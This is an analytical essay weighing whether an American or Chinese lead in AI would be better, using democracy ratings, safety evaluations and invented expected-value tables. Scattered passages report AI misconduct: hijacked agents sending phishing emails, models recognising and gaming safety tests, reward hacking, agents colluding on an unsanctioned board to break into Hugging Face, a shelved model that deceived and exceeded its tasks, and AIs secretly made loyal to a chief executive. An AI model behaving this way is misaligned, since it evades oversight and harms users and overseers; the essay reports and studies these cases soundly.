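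Many people who make the race argument put it less carefully. In *China Derangement Syndrome*, Arjun Panickssery collects examples, including the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants America to win so that a "much darker Chinese vision" does not displace "our way of life". This gives a reader in Kenya no reason to take sides, since neither way of life is Kenyan. A claim about courts and elections might give that reader a reason, because someone in Kenya can check it.

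### Being able to correct mistakes

Aschenbrenner's version of the argument, in *Situational Awareness*, relies on democracies being able to correct their errors rather than on their having better values. He quotes the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote that "time has upset many fighting faiths". If past generations were wrong about important things, ours probably is too, and a government that used superintelligence to lock in its present beliefs would also lock in its mistakes. Aschenbrenner thinks anyone with this power would find it terribly hard to resist using it. So he trusts arrangements that let people argue, experiment and change course more than he trusts any ruler.

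Dictatorships change course too, but often only after the ruler dies or somebody overthrows him. Mao Zedong led China until he died in 1976, and the Communist Party turned decisively towards markets only after that. Aschenbrenner quotes an estimate that 40 to 80 million people died under Mao from starvation, persecution, prison labour and executions. Robot soldiers that never mutiny would make a ruler much harder to overthrow, and an AI could go on enforcing his wishes after his death.

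A democracy can replace its leaders without waiting for them to die or be overthrown. But this works only if an incumbent who loses an election leaves office, and robots that could crush an uprising in Beijing could also protect an American president who refused to go. The premise is therefore about probabilities, since lock-in is less likely in a democracy but still possible.

### The record

Aschenbrenner admits he does not know what the CCP intends, so he argues from what it has done. It put a million Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, in camps in Xinjiang and crushed political freedom in Hong Kong. The authorities track phones, censor text messages, keep DNA databases and recruit citizens to report on their neighbours. Police have brought in families whose children joined protests abroad. Xi Jinping, the party's leader, can stay in power for life.

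The camps show what this government will do to people it sees as a threat. The argument is about correcting errors, so it matters even more that no Chinese court, newspaper or election could stop the camps. Xi's open-ended rule bears on the premise most directly, because it removes a limit on how long one person's mistakes can last.

Critics respond by citing the American record. In April 2025, someone who was a citizen of neither country asked on LessWrong, *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* ("USG" is the US government). Commenters cited the destruction of Native American peoples, the detention camp at Guantánamo Bay and the wiretapping of allied leaders. Another commenter, who thought both countries deeply flawed, replied that the police state in Xinjiang seemed worse than anything the United States had done to its own citizens. That comparison leaves out enslaved people,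 whom American law did not count as citizens.

The United States has corrected some of its wrongs, but slowly. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), the annual survey by V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, reports that most analysts date real American democracy from 1965, when the Voting Rights Act prohibited racial discrimination in voting. That was 176 years after the first president took office, and ending slavery had taken a civil war. Elections and courts make correction possible, but they can leave a terrible wrong in place for generations, especially when its victims cannot vote.

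One commenter on LessWrong objected to treating China as an arbitrary tyranny. The commenter argued that the party claims to represent the masses, and that if a leader becomes unpopular enough, popular anger forces the party back on course. Factions inside the party also compete. But leaders respond to popular anger largely because they fear it. With better surveillance, they would know more about what people want but have less reason to act on it.

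### Swapping the governments

If China had competitive elections, independent courts and a free press, and the United States were a one-party state whose president ruled for life, Aschenbrenner's argument about correcting errors would commit him to wanting China to win. If he and others who use the argument accept that conclusion, the premise passes this test, and their preference for the United States rests on facts about the two governments, which can change.

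Other parts of his chapter are harder to swap. He writes that "we owe our peace and freedom to American economic and military preeminence", and he hopes to rely on the wisdom of the Framers of the US Constitution. A reader can accept his point about correcting errors without accepting either of these.

Support for an imaginary China is easy to promise, so Taiwan, a real democracy with a mostly ethnic Chinese population, is a better test. On V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1, Taiwan scored 0.70 for 2025. The United States scored 0.57 and ranked 51st, while Denmark ranked first with 0.88. Someone who cared only about checks on rulers should be at least as pleased by a Taiwanese lead as by an American one, and more pleased still by a Danish one. The premise supports an American lead only because none of the 50 countries ranked above the United States is a serious rival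 for the lead.

Taiwan also shows that Chinese culture does not rule out accountable government. It shares much of its cultural heritage with Hong Kong and mainland China, yet Nord and colleagues score Taiwan at 0.70, Hong Kong at 0.14 and mainland China at 0.04.

Several commenters on LessWrong blamed culture, arguing for instance that the Confucian tradition teaches people less concern for outsiders than the Western one does. Another commenter replied with a 2011 study by Christian Welzel, who used survey data from 87 countries to measure support for values such as personal autonomy, gender equality and free expression. Japan scored higher than the United States and Britain. Once Welzel controlled for education and access to knowledge, the difference between Asia and the West was no longer statistically significant. A writer who moves from "the CCP" to "the Chinese" therefore replaces a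 claim about a ruling party with one about a people, and the evidence for the second is much weaker.

### The ratings for 2025

V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index combines measures of election quality and related freedoms with a "liberal component", which covers checks on the executive, the rule of law and civil liberties. Five or more country experts typically score each indicator. Freedom House, an American organisation, publishes a separate rating out of 100.

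| Rating for 2025 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| V-Dem Liberal Democracy Index (0 to 1) | 0.57, 51st of 179 | 0.04, 171st |
| V-Dem electoral democracy (0 to 1) | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| V-Dem liberal component (0 to 1) | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| Freedom House total (0 to 100) | 81, Free | 9, Not Free |
| Freedom House civil liberties (0 to 60) | 49 | 11 |

Freedom House's totals for the United States and China, in *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) and its entry for China, are as far apart as V-Dem's scores. Such ratings depend on judgement, and Pew Research Center's *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America's democracy* notes that some academics have criticised them. But no plausible error would place China above the United States. V-Dem's uncertainty range for the United States is 0.51 to 0.62.

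However, V-Dem's score for the United States fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.75 in 2024, and then to 0.57 the next year. That last drop, of 24%, was the largest one-year drop for the United States in data going back to 1789. Only 36 of the 25,464 yearly country scores in V-Dem's records were down by more from the year before. Freedom House lowered its score for the United States by less than 4%, from 84 to 81, although it says that no country it rates Free fell further.

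The fall was steepest in the checks that the government premise relies on. V-Dem's measure of how far Congress constrains the president fell from 0.86 to 0.61, its lowest in over a century, and its measure for the courts fell from 0.90 to 0.84. Nord and colleagues report that President Trump signed 225 executive orders in 2025, while Congress passed 49 laws, almost all of them minor. Trump also dismissed the independent inspectors general of at least 17 agencies. The scores for elections held steady, but they are based on the 2024 vote and do not yet reflect the midterm elections of November 2026.

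Three more years like 2025 would bring the United States down to roughly China's level in the ratings. That would be extraordinary, and the ratings give no reason to expect it. But Nord and colleagues calculate that Viktor Orbán took more than four years to do as much damage in Hungary as was done in the United States in 2025. If superintelligence is only a few years away, as the race argument assumes, a government can change a good deal before it arrives.

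### Whose orders an American AI would follow

The ratings describe governments, but American voters might have no control over an AI built in America. One LessWrong commenter's list of things it might be aligned with includes the Trump administration, the Constitution, the leadership of Google or OpenAI, and the general opinion of the English-speaking internet. An AI that obeyed a company's chief executive would not be democratic, even if it were built in America.

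Another commenter noticed that a defender of the United States was comparing the values of the American people with the conduct of China's leaders. Swapping the countries exposes the mismatch, because comparing Chinese public opinion with the White House's behaviour would look just as lopsided. The defender replied that the comparison was fair because a free culture restrains American leaders and nothing similar restrains Xi. That may be so, but the two were already arguing about how well that culture restrains American leaders.

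People in the discussion also disagreed about who would control powerful AI. Some expected the companies to keep control because the administration lacked the ability to take over an AI project. Others thought executives would give in as soon as the government pressured them. In the comments on *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse*, a June 2026 essay on the same site, its author argued that no government would leave such a technology in private hands, just as none would have let private companies keep the first nuclear bomb.

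One defender of the argument replies that an American who wanted to seize power through AI would need accomplices. A group of capable researchers would have to agree to something plainly illegal, trust one another not to defect, and hide it from the state. The defender adds that party officials inside Chinese companies already report up to Xi, so he would not need a conspiracy. But the researchers might be AIs, which weakens this reply. A chief executive could order them to make their successors secretly loyal to him, and no human employee would have to know.

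The question became practical in 2026, when the US government and Anthropic, who had been partners, fell into a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that the company had a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million and that its model Claude ran on classified networks. The June 2026 essay accuses the White House of trying to harm an American company that had legitimate safety concerns, and of being open to using AI for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

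Both sides can cite the dispute. A government that punishes a company for setting limits on surveillance is behaving as the critics feared. But an American company can challenge its government in public and in court, which would be far more dangerous for a Chinese company. Whether such limits hold is a harder test, because even if judges protect a company that refuses, the government can take its business to a more willing competitor.

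Amodei had already warned that democracies could misuse AI. The four tools he fears most are swarms of autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, personalised propaganda that works on someone for years, and an AI strategist he calls a "virtual Bismarck". He thinks the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution already prohibits mass surveillance of Americans, but that AI may create situations its drafters never foresaw, so he wants new laws or even a constitutional amendment. The Decoder adds that Claude is available through Palantir, whose software US immigration officers use to track migrants. That does not break Amodei's rules, but it shows how a product sold to defend democracy could strengthen a government against people at home.

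### If the technology removes the checks

The government premise also conflicts with the advantage premise, which few advocates discuss. If whoever first has superintelligence gains dominance over everyone else, that includes dominance over Congress, the Supreme Court and the voters. A commenter on LessWrong argued that any group in control of a superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over the rest of its own country, and that the checks that make a democracy democratic would stop working. Another thought that human political systems would all look alike beside such a power, since neither the *Communist Manifesto* nor the *Federalist Papers* was written with it in mind.

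So the more strongly a writer asserts the advantage premise, the less the writer can rely on elections to restrain the winner. On a weaker version of the premise, AI would make a country much stronger over several years. If several companies also had comparable systems, no single person would gain control overnight, and courts and voters would have time to respond.

Even on the strong version, existing institutions may affect who first controls the AI and which rules it is given. One commenter argued that the American public could change its government during the early years of the technology, and might move quickly towards sharing the wealth if AI took people's jobs. That is a real advantage over China, but it lasts only until somebody has enough power to ignore the next election.

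### The government in office and the lasting state

A commenter on the June 2026 essay warned against confusing the present American government with the American state, since governments there change often. The author replied that foreign policy changes less than leaders do, and pointed out that Joe Biden and Donald Trump had both firmly supported Israel. In the 2025 discussion, one participant who distrusted both leaders thought the best argument for America was that Trump would be gone within four years. Another thought earlier administrations might have kept behaving democratically out of habit, even with overwhelming power, but that the present one was much more willing to test its limits.

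How much the long record counts depends on when superintelligence arrives. According to Pew Research Center, V-Dem had consistently scored the United States at 0.80 or higher before 2017. If superintelligence arrives in 2045, that history is probably a better guide than one bad year. But lock-in would happen at a particular moment, under whoever held office then. An average over several decades does little to help a writer who expects superintelligence by 2028, because that writer has to defend the government of 2028.

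China's government can change as well, so a critic who is told that Trump will leave may reasonably ask whether Xi's successor might be milder. The US Constitution requires Trump to leave office in January 2029, but no rule sets a date for Xi's departure. An advocate of the government premise should rest the argument on this difference, because it does not depend on anyone's opinion of either man.

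### Conduct at home and conduct abroad

How a government treats its own people may be a poor guide to how it would treat everyone else. Panickssery distinguishes several outcomes that people might fear from a Chinese victory. A China with powerful AI might overthrow Western governments, become so rich and admired that other countries copied its system, or only make its own government impossible to overthrow. He thinks most of the statements he quotes are about conquest, and that this fear is unfounded because China is not an aggressive nation.

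Aschenbrenner disagrees, citing China's threats to take Taiwan by force and its wish for a world order centred on itself. Beijing considers Taiwan part of China, so even an invasion would not prove that it meant to conquer Europe or America, though the people of Taiwan would still lose their democracy.

Opinions on LessWrong about the American record were just as divided. One commenter credited the United States with mostly letting other countries go their own way even when its nuclear weapons gave it extreme military dominance. Others held it responsible for millions of deaths. Another commenter argued that Americans tend to regard their values as true for everyone, while a Chinese AI might consider Confucian ideas good for China and leave foreigners to ideas it considered inferior. On that view, America has the more attractive values but is also more likely to impose them on the whole world.

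Amodei's rules also treat citizens and foreigners differently. He would forbid democracies to use mass propaganda on their own citizens, but he wants their intelligence services to use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". There is a case for this, since people living under censorship may want the information. But it shows that a democracy's checks mainly protect its own citizens. A Kenyan, for example, cannot vote an American president out, and the Fourth Amendment gives her little protection.

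People outside both competing countries do benefit indirectly from American democracy. American reporters can expose what their government does in Africa, and American voters can end a war, but they will do so mainly when they care about it. American democracy therefore gives outsiders some reason to expect that a harmful American policy will eventually change, but much less reason to expect that the United States will treat them kindly.

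### How bad would permanent CCP rule be?

Racing can be worth a large risk only if the alternative is very bad, and it may not be. *Most Technologies Aren't Races* argues that Xi put Uyghurs in camps because he feared a revolt, and asks why he would do so once nobody could revolt. The question is fair, but authoritarian governments have rarely eased repression just because they felt secure, and a ruler may repress people for reasons other than fear.

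Some commenters on LessWrong expected the CCP to share the wealth from AI more fairly than American billionaires would. Xi has campaigned against inequality and corruption, but he has also attacked what he calls "welfarism", and in recessions his government has preferred to support industry rather than give money to households.

Suppose the average person under permanent CCP rule lived fairly well, perhaps because an AI planned the economy without the blunders that caused Mao's famine. Somebody who cares about the very long run could still see an enormous loss. Over the past few centuries, people have come to take the interests of women, minorities and animals more seriously, usually because somebody was free to defend an unpopular opinion. If there is more moral progress to make, a society that tolerates odd ideas is more likely to make it. A commenter on *Why is it worse for x risk for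 China to win the AI race?* reports that people who want America to win mainly fear a much less valuable future, rather than a higher chance that AI takes over.

This extends Aschenbrenner's argument about correcting errors to a much longer period. It has the same weakness, since it assumes that American society would still be free after the transition. Free societies also produce terrible ideas, such as factory farming in the United States.

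An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on these judgements. It values a free and changeable future at 1 and a disaster, such as an AI that escapes control, at 0, and assumes that a Chinese victory has a 90% chance of ending in lock-in. The table gives the highest risk of disaster at which an American victory would still be as good as a Chinese victory with no risk of disaster.

| Value of a locked-in future | If the US has a 30% chance of lock-in | If the US has an 80% chance of lock-in |
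|---|---|---|
| 0 (as bad as disaster) | 86% | 50% |
| 0.6 (tolerable but stagnant) | 27% | 6% |

Every figure would be higher if the Chinese project also carried a risk of disaster. The American government looks better than the Chinese one in all four cases. But someone who expects life under a permanent ruler to be tolerable, and who doubts that checks on the American government would survive, should accept very little extra risk for an American victory.

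Real decisions also rarely determine which country wins. As a commenter on LessWrong observed, the practical choice is more often whether China gets the technology three to six months after the United States or six to twelve. Suppose a policy raises the chance that the United States is first from 80% to 85%. Under the assumptions that gave 27% in the table, that policy would justify an added risk of disaster of at most about 1.4%.

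## Whether one country would build it more safely

Comparisons between an American future and a Chinese one assume that somebody in Washington or Beijing would control the AI. If nobody can control a superintelligence, it makes little difference which country built it, because neither American voters nor the CCP would decide what it did.

Tegmark's argument in *The Hopium Wars* depends on this condition. He distinguishes an arms race, in which the winner ends up better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively as soon as either one wins. He thinks the race to AGI is a suicide race because companies are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it.

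Tegmark gives technical reasons for his pessimism. Most alignment work on language models trains them not to say bad things, rather than not to want bad things. He compares this to teaching a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. He also expects the first AGI to combine language models with memory, databases and other tools, and he calls research on controlling such hybrids extremely primitive. He thinks it highly unlikely that anyone will find a solution in time if companies keep scaling up as fast as they can.

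Amodei and Aschenbrenner agree with Tegmark that AI smarter than people could take over, but they think its makers can probably keep control. Someone who expects to test a powerful system in a sealed laboratory before releasing it can race without thinking the race suicidal. A commenter on Tegmark's essay thought the main question was whether loss of control is a greater danger than lasting authoritarianism. The commenter put Amodei's estimate of the chance of catastrophe at 5 to 25%, and guessed that he would put the chance of permanent authoritarian rule, if nobody acted to prevent it, at 50 to 75%. For anyone with those estimates, the winner's government matters a great deal.

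Tegmark's proposal treats the two countries alike. Each would adopt binding safety standards for its own sake, as it already does for medicines and aircraft, and would allow AGI only when its makers could show with numbers that the risk was small. He also argues that a company with a real plan for controlling AGI should want to share it with competitors, since a competitor's controlled AGI is better for everyone than an uncontrolled one. By the same reasoning, an American who fears that a Chinese AI will escape should want Chinese engineers to have the best American safety research, except where it would also make their models more powerful.

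If control is a matter of odds, the odds may differ between countries. According to the safety premise, they are worse in China.

### Figures on Chinese developers

Anthropic reports that 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published safety evaluations, and that none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) describes a later count by the American research firm SemiAnalysis, which reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 of the models, and only nine of those had results published at or before launch.

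The companies may have run tests and kept the results private. The count also goes back to 2021, before ChatGPT, when few developers anywhere published such tests. To say how far behind China is, someone would have to count American releases the same way. Still, outsiders have little reason to trust tests they cannot see, and results that appear after launch come too late to inform the decision to release a model.

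Anthropic's jailbreak comparison, 94% compliance against 8%, comes from *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025 by NIST, the US standards agency. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. The 94% figure is for R1-0528, the most secure of the three. Agents based on that model were also, on average, 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

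Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, presented the results as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said they made clear that American AI dominates. If a Chinese ministry had tested American models, called them adversary AI and announced that Chinese AI dominated, American readers would want someone else to repeat the tests before believing the result. Chinese readers can reasonably ask for the same check on CAISI's tests.

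Some independent support comes from an April 2026 assessment, cited by Anthropic, of Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In that assessment, Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons far more often than American frontier models did. *Red Lines*, a policy report on seven Chinese developers, provides less independent evidence than it seems to, because its claim that DeepSeek agents are 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions repeats CAISI's figure.

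TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran model weights on its own machines instead of using the companies' services, so the tests excluded any filters that DeepSeek adds to its own service. This is a fair test of a model that anyone can download, since a criminal can run the weights too.

Jailbreak scores measure how well a model resists misuse, and a model that refuses every criminal request might still deceive its developers. The hijacking test is more relevant to the safety premise because the agents stopped doing what their users had asked, but they were following a human attacker's instructions rather than pursuing aims of their own.

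### Chinese safety work and Chinese rules

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments closely resembling those that developers from around the world had made at a summit in Seoul. Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) wrote in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that Chinese safety work was far less mature than American work, and that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, though compliance was patchy worldwide. A reader called the article misleading and replied that DeepSeek and other companies had disclosed in July 2025 how they were carrying out the Chinese commitments.

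Safety research in China has grown quickly. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* reports that Chinese output rose from a couple of safety papers a month in 2023 to between 50 and 60 by mid-2026, based on a database kept by Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that tracks the subject. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) points out that the research groups are concentrated at universities. Their papers make Chinese AI safer only if companies use them.

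Some companies appear to be taking more care. In the autumn of 2026, Concordia AI reported that Z.ai had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages and that ByteDance had set up a safety department. DeepSeek was working on reward hacking, in which a model games its grading instead of doing the task. Concordia's results from monitoring frontier models were less encouraging. In May it found that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated, and in August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold.

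Chinese officials have also begun to discuss the risk of losing control of AI. *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk but gave it medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. By September 2026, China's AI regulator was drawing attention to the risk.

Chinese rules demand more than American ones in some respects. The *AI Safety Index* (2025) from the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, reports that China has binding requirements for content labelling and incident reporting, and voluntary national standards for managing risk. It concludes that these give Chinese firms "stronger baseline accountability" than Western firms on some indicators. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that the main American developers had published fuller safety frameworks, but that these have "weak teeth".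 Some lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

"Safety" can also mean different things in the two countries. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that the Chinese Communist Party's political goals remain central to its plans for AI, and that key parts of the state's idea of AI safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". A rule that stops a chatbot from discussing the Tiananmen Square protests may count as a safety rule in Beijing, but it does nothing to stop an AI from escaping.

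### A party that fears losing power

The June 2026 LessWrong essay that questions whether a Chinese victory would be much worse reverses the safety premise. It suggests that the more someone believes the CCP cares only about keeping power, the more they should trust it to stop a rogue AI.

The idea comes from Victor Shih, an expert on Chinese politics, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. As Shih recalled it, Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier responsible for cybersecurity, said in a speech at Davos that China could not go all out on AI without knowing what the brakes were. Shih said the party is very afraid that someone, even one of its own members, will use AI to take its power. He expects it to place people in government agencies and companies to stop an AI if necessary. He is "all but certain" that somebody at DeepSeek's headquarters can already shut its AI down, because every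 major Chinese internet company has a team that can do this.

When Patel asked what would make them do it, Shih gave the example of an AI producing material about Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, faster than the censors could control it. Censors would notice that at once, but an AI quietly preparing to escape might produce nothing forbidden.

DeepSeek also cannot switch off copies of a model that people elsewhere have downloaded. This matters more as open models improve. CAISI (2026) judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to be probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with overall abilities similar to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025.

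The essay also describes a weakness of authoritarian systems. An official under pressure to win the race might ignore a fault, or fix it superficially, to avoid a reputation as a troublemaker. A worried Chinese engineer would have to report the problem to superiors and hope that someone powerful wanted to hear it, since the state has punished people for speaking publicly about real dangers. An American engineer can go to the press, but the essay predicts that the US government would act only after a public outcry, which might come too late.

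China's recent conduct partly supports Shih's view. Shih cites court rulings, publicised by the Chinese government, that protect workers from losing their jobs to AI. These rulings slow adoption and suggest that Beijing will put other goals ahead of speed. However, Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, reports that when American AI leaders called for slower development in September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering". President Trump called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy", and neither government agreed to slow down. Xi said during his visit to Washington that AI must remain under human control, but a government can want to be able to stop AI in an emergency without wanting to develop it more slowly.

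Part of Shih's argument also applies to the United States. A president or a company's chief executive would lose power to an escaped AI just as surely as Xi would. The difference is that the CCP already has people inside companies who can intervene, though they would help only if they recognised the danger.

### Do censored models lie more?

The essay found little evidence that censorship itself makes Chinese models more dangerous. Some people worry that training a model to give false accounts of political events could teach it to deceive, and that it might later use that skill against its developer. In the most recent comparison the essay cites, Z.ai's GLM-5 had the lowest deception rate, at 14.5%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B had rates of 46.77% and 58.65%.

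These were the only two American models in the comparison. Both are open-weight and far weaker than the best systems OpenAI sells, so their scores reveal little about the most advanced American models. The author also cites LieCraft, a game with hidden roles. Claude 3.7 was the best at deceiving, followed by GPT-4o, and both did better than every Chinese model in the study. But the game measured skill at lying rather than willingness to lie, and all the models were old by 2026. The results don't support the theory about censorship, but they cannot rule it out for newer models.

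Low deception rates are also hard to interpret because models can sometimes tell they are being tested. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* describes experiments by Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, which placed models in fictional scenarios that threatened their goals or continued operation. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 60% for evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise such a test. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. A model that behaves well because it has recognised a test may behave worse in ordinary use, whichever country it comes from.

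### A break-in and a shelved model

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be learning how the evaluation scored them. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". In November, according to the Los Angeles Times, California sued the company, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

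The incident is more direct evidence about control than any jailbreak score, because the agents got past limits their own developer had set. It also gives reason to doubt that powerful systems can be tested safely in a sealed laboratory.

If the agents had belonged to DeepSeek, many Americans would probably have suspected a cyberattack by the Chinese state. Once they accepted that it was an accident, they would have cited it as evidence that Chinese laboratories cannot control what they build. By the same standard, the real break-in is evidence that OpenAI could not control what it had built. A Chinese writer who used it to show that American developers are reckless would be judging a whole country by one company, as the Americans in this example would be.

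Some differences between the countries would still matter after the swap. American companies have the most capable models, which gives them more opportunities for this kind of accident. A weaker Chinese model might have failed to break in, but that would not make its developer more careful.

The public also learned a lot about OpenAI's failure because METR could publish its findings and California could sue. A similar accident in China might have stayed secret. To use invented numbers, if each country had ten such incidents and the public heard about eight of the American ones but only two of the Chinese ones, American AI would look four times as accident-prone even though the true rates were equal. The lack of a well-known Chinese equivalent to the Hugging Face break-in is therefore only weak evidence that Chinese developers are safer. This openness is also an American advantage, since other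 developers can learn only from accidents they hear about.

Two months after the break-in, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it showed more deception and had trouble staying within its permitted tasks.

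An admirer of OpenAI can rightly cite its decision to shelve the model as proof that its safety checks work, even in a competitive market, and a critic can rightly answer that OpenAI had trained a model it did not trust. If DeepSeek had shelved a model for the same reasons, American readers might have noticed mainly that the model was untrustworthy, or suspected that the Communist Party had ordered the delay. A fair reader would give both companies equal credit for holding back such a model and equal blame for training it. The credit should be modest, because a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a poor product. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

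### Control multiplied by value

One calculation can include both a country's safety and its government. Let p be the chance that a country keeps control of the superintelligence it builds, and let V be the value of the future if it does. If loss of control is worth 0, the expected value of that country's victory is p × V. An American victory is better than a Chinese one if p × V is higher for the United States.

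All the numbers below are invented. V is assumed to be 0.9 for the United States and 0.6 for China, on a scale where the best realistic future is worth 1.

| Chance of control, US | Chance of control, China | Value of a US victory | Value of a Chinese victory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 80% | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| 80% | 100% | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| 4% | 4% | 0.036 | 0.024 |
| 4% | 7% | 0.036 | 0.042 |

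If both countries are equally likely to keep control of AI, the one with the better government is the better winner. With controlled AI valued at 0.9 under the United States and 0.6 under China, a Chinese victory is better only if China is more than 1.5 times as likely to keep control. That is impossible once the American chance exceeds two-thirds. Someone who thinks the Chinese system would use AI better can swap the two values, and the United States would then need to be more than 1.5 times as likely to keep control.

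The rows with a 4% chance of control are close to Tegmark's view of the race. If both countries have that chance, an American victory is worth only 0.012 more than a Chinese one. Raising the chance from 4% to 50% would add 0.414 to the value of an American victory and 0.276 to the value of a Chinese one. Either gain is more than 20 times the difference between the winners. Small differences in care also matter more when control is this unlikely. If China's chance were 7% and America's stayed at 4%, China's greater chance would outweigh the American advantage in government.

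Nobody has measured p for either country. American developers disclose more and their safety research is more mature, so their chance is probably somewhat better at a given level of capability. But a ratio as large as 1.5 in either direction would be surprising, because the main obstacle is a scientific problem neither country has solved, and researchers in both work from much of the same literature. Elmgren and colleagues note that Shanghai AI Lab, which is state-backed, even used testing software from the British government's AI safety institute.

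For someone who thinks permanent dictatorship would be worse than losing control of AI, V is negative for a dictatorship. A dictatorship that builds AI carefully is then worse than one that builds it carelessly, because it is more likely to keep control of the AI and make its rule permanent.

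## National identity in AI forecasts

Nobody can yet measure how likely either country is to keep control of a superintelligence, or what China would do if the United States stopped racing, so any estimates are judgements. Suppose an American forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that China would keep racing if the United States stopped, then realises that an equally able colleague who grew up in Shanghai would probably say 40%. The American may believe 80% because of where she was born, which has no bearing on what China would do.

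### Oxford or Harvard

Philosophers call this the problem of irrelevant influences. *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) takes its main example from G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation tended to accept the distinction between analytic statements, which are true by meaning alone ("bachelors are unmarried"), and synthetic statements, whose truth depends on the world. Those trained at Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen concluded that in some sense he accepted the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, and he found that disturbing.

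A history like this can't always make a belief irrational, because upbringing affects nearly everything people think and hardly any beliefs would survive. But sometimes it does. Vavova imagines an experiment in which people watch a video and then read data suggesting that pet therapy helps elderly patients. Afterwards they learn that hidden images in the video had primed half of them to find the data convincing. A participant can't reasonably reply, "Pet therapy works, and I believe it works, so I wasn't primed." She has a 50% chance of having been primed, and she can't use her opinion of pet therapy to work out which group she was in.

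Vavova argues that people should lower their confidence in a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the belief or on the arguments for it. The bare possibility of error isn't enough. She rejects a stricter rule that would require people to prove their reliability before believing anything, because nobody could do that for all their beliefs at once.

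By this rule, Cohen should have become less confident, because he considered the two schools equally good and at least one group of students had to be wrong. But he could have kept his view if he had known that Harvard's leading professor was so charismatic that students adopted his opinions, while Oxford's was dull. The professors' charm doesn't depend on whether the distinction is sound.

White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, thinks that worries about how we came by a belief are about disagreement. In his view, we should be troubled because other intelligent people believe otherwise, and the origin of our own belief gives us no further reason for doubt. Vavova answers that if a dictator brainwashed everybody into the same belief, nobody would disagree, but people would still have reason to doubt it. If she is right, a team of American forecasters should consider whether their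 nationality shaped their beliefs, even if they have no Chinese colleagues to disagree with them.

Schoenfield (2014) argues in *Permission to Believe* that the same evidence sometimes permits more than one rational response, and that this removes some of the worry. Her argument helps a philosopher more than a forecaster, who wants to be accurate as well as reasonable. Estimates of 80% and 40% might both be reasonable, but one will turn out to be closer to what happens.

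### When a background supplies evidence

How far the American forecaster should move depends on how likely it is that her background has distorted her judgement. Suppose she thinks her colleague's 40% is the right answer if it has. If the chance of distortion is 50%, she should lower her estimate from 80% to 60%, halfway to her colleague's. If the chance is 10%, she should lower it only to 76%.

A forecaster's background can also give her relevant evidence. Someone who grew up in Shanghai reads Chinese policy documents in the original and may know which official slogans local governments act on and which they ignore. Her American colleague may understand Congress similarly well. Each should therefore give more weight to the other's views on that person's country. The claim that China would race alone is about the Chinese government, so on that question the American should revise their view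 more than she should.

She may have independent reasons to adjust her forecast less in response to a Chinese colleague's. Censorship limits what people in China can read, and a forecaster who lives there may publish something milder than she believes. Both reasons are much weaker if the colleague has worked in Toronto for 15 years.

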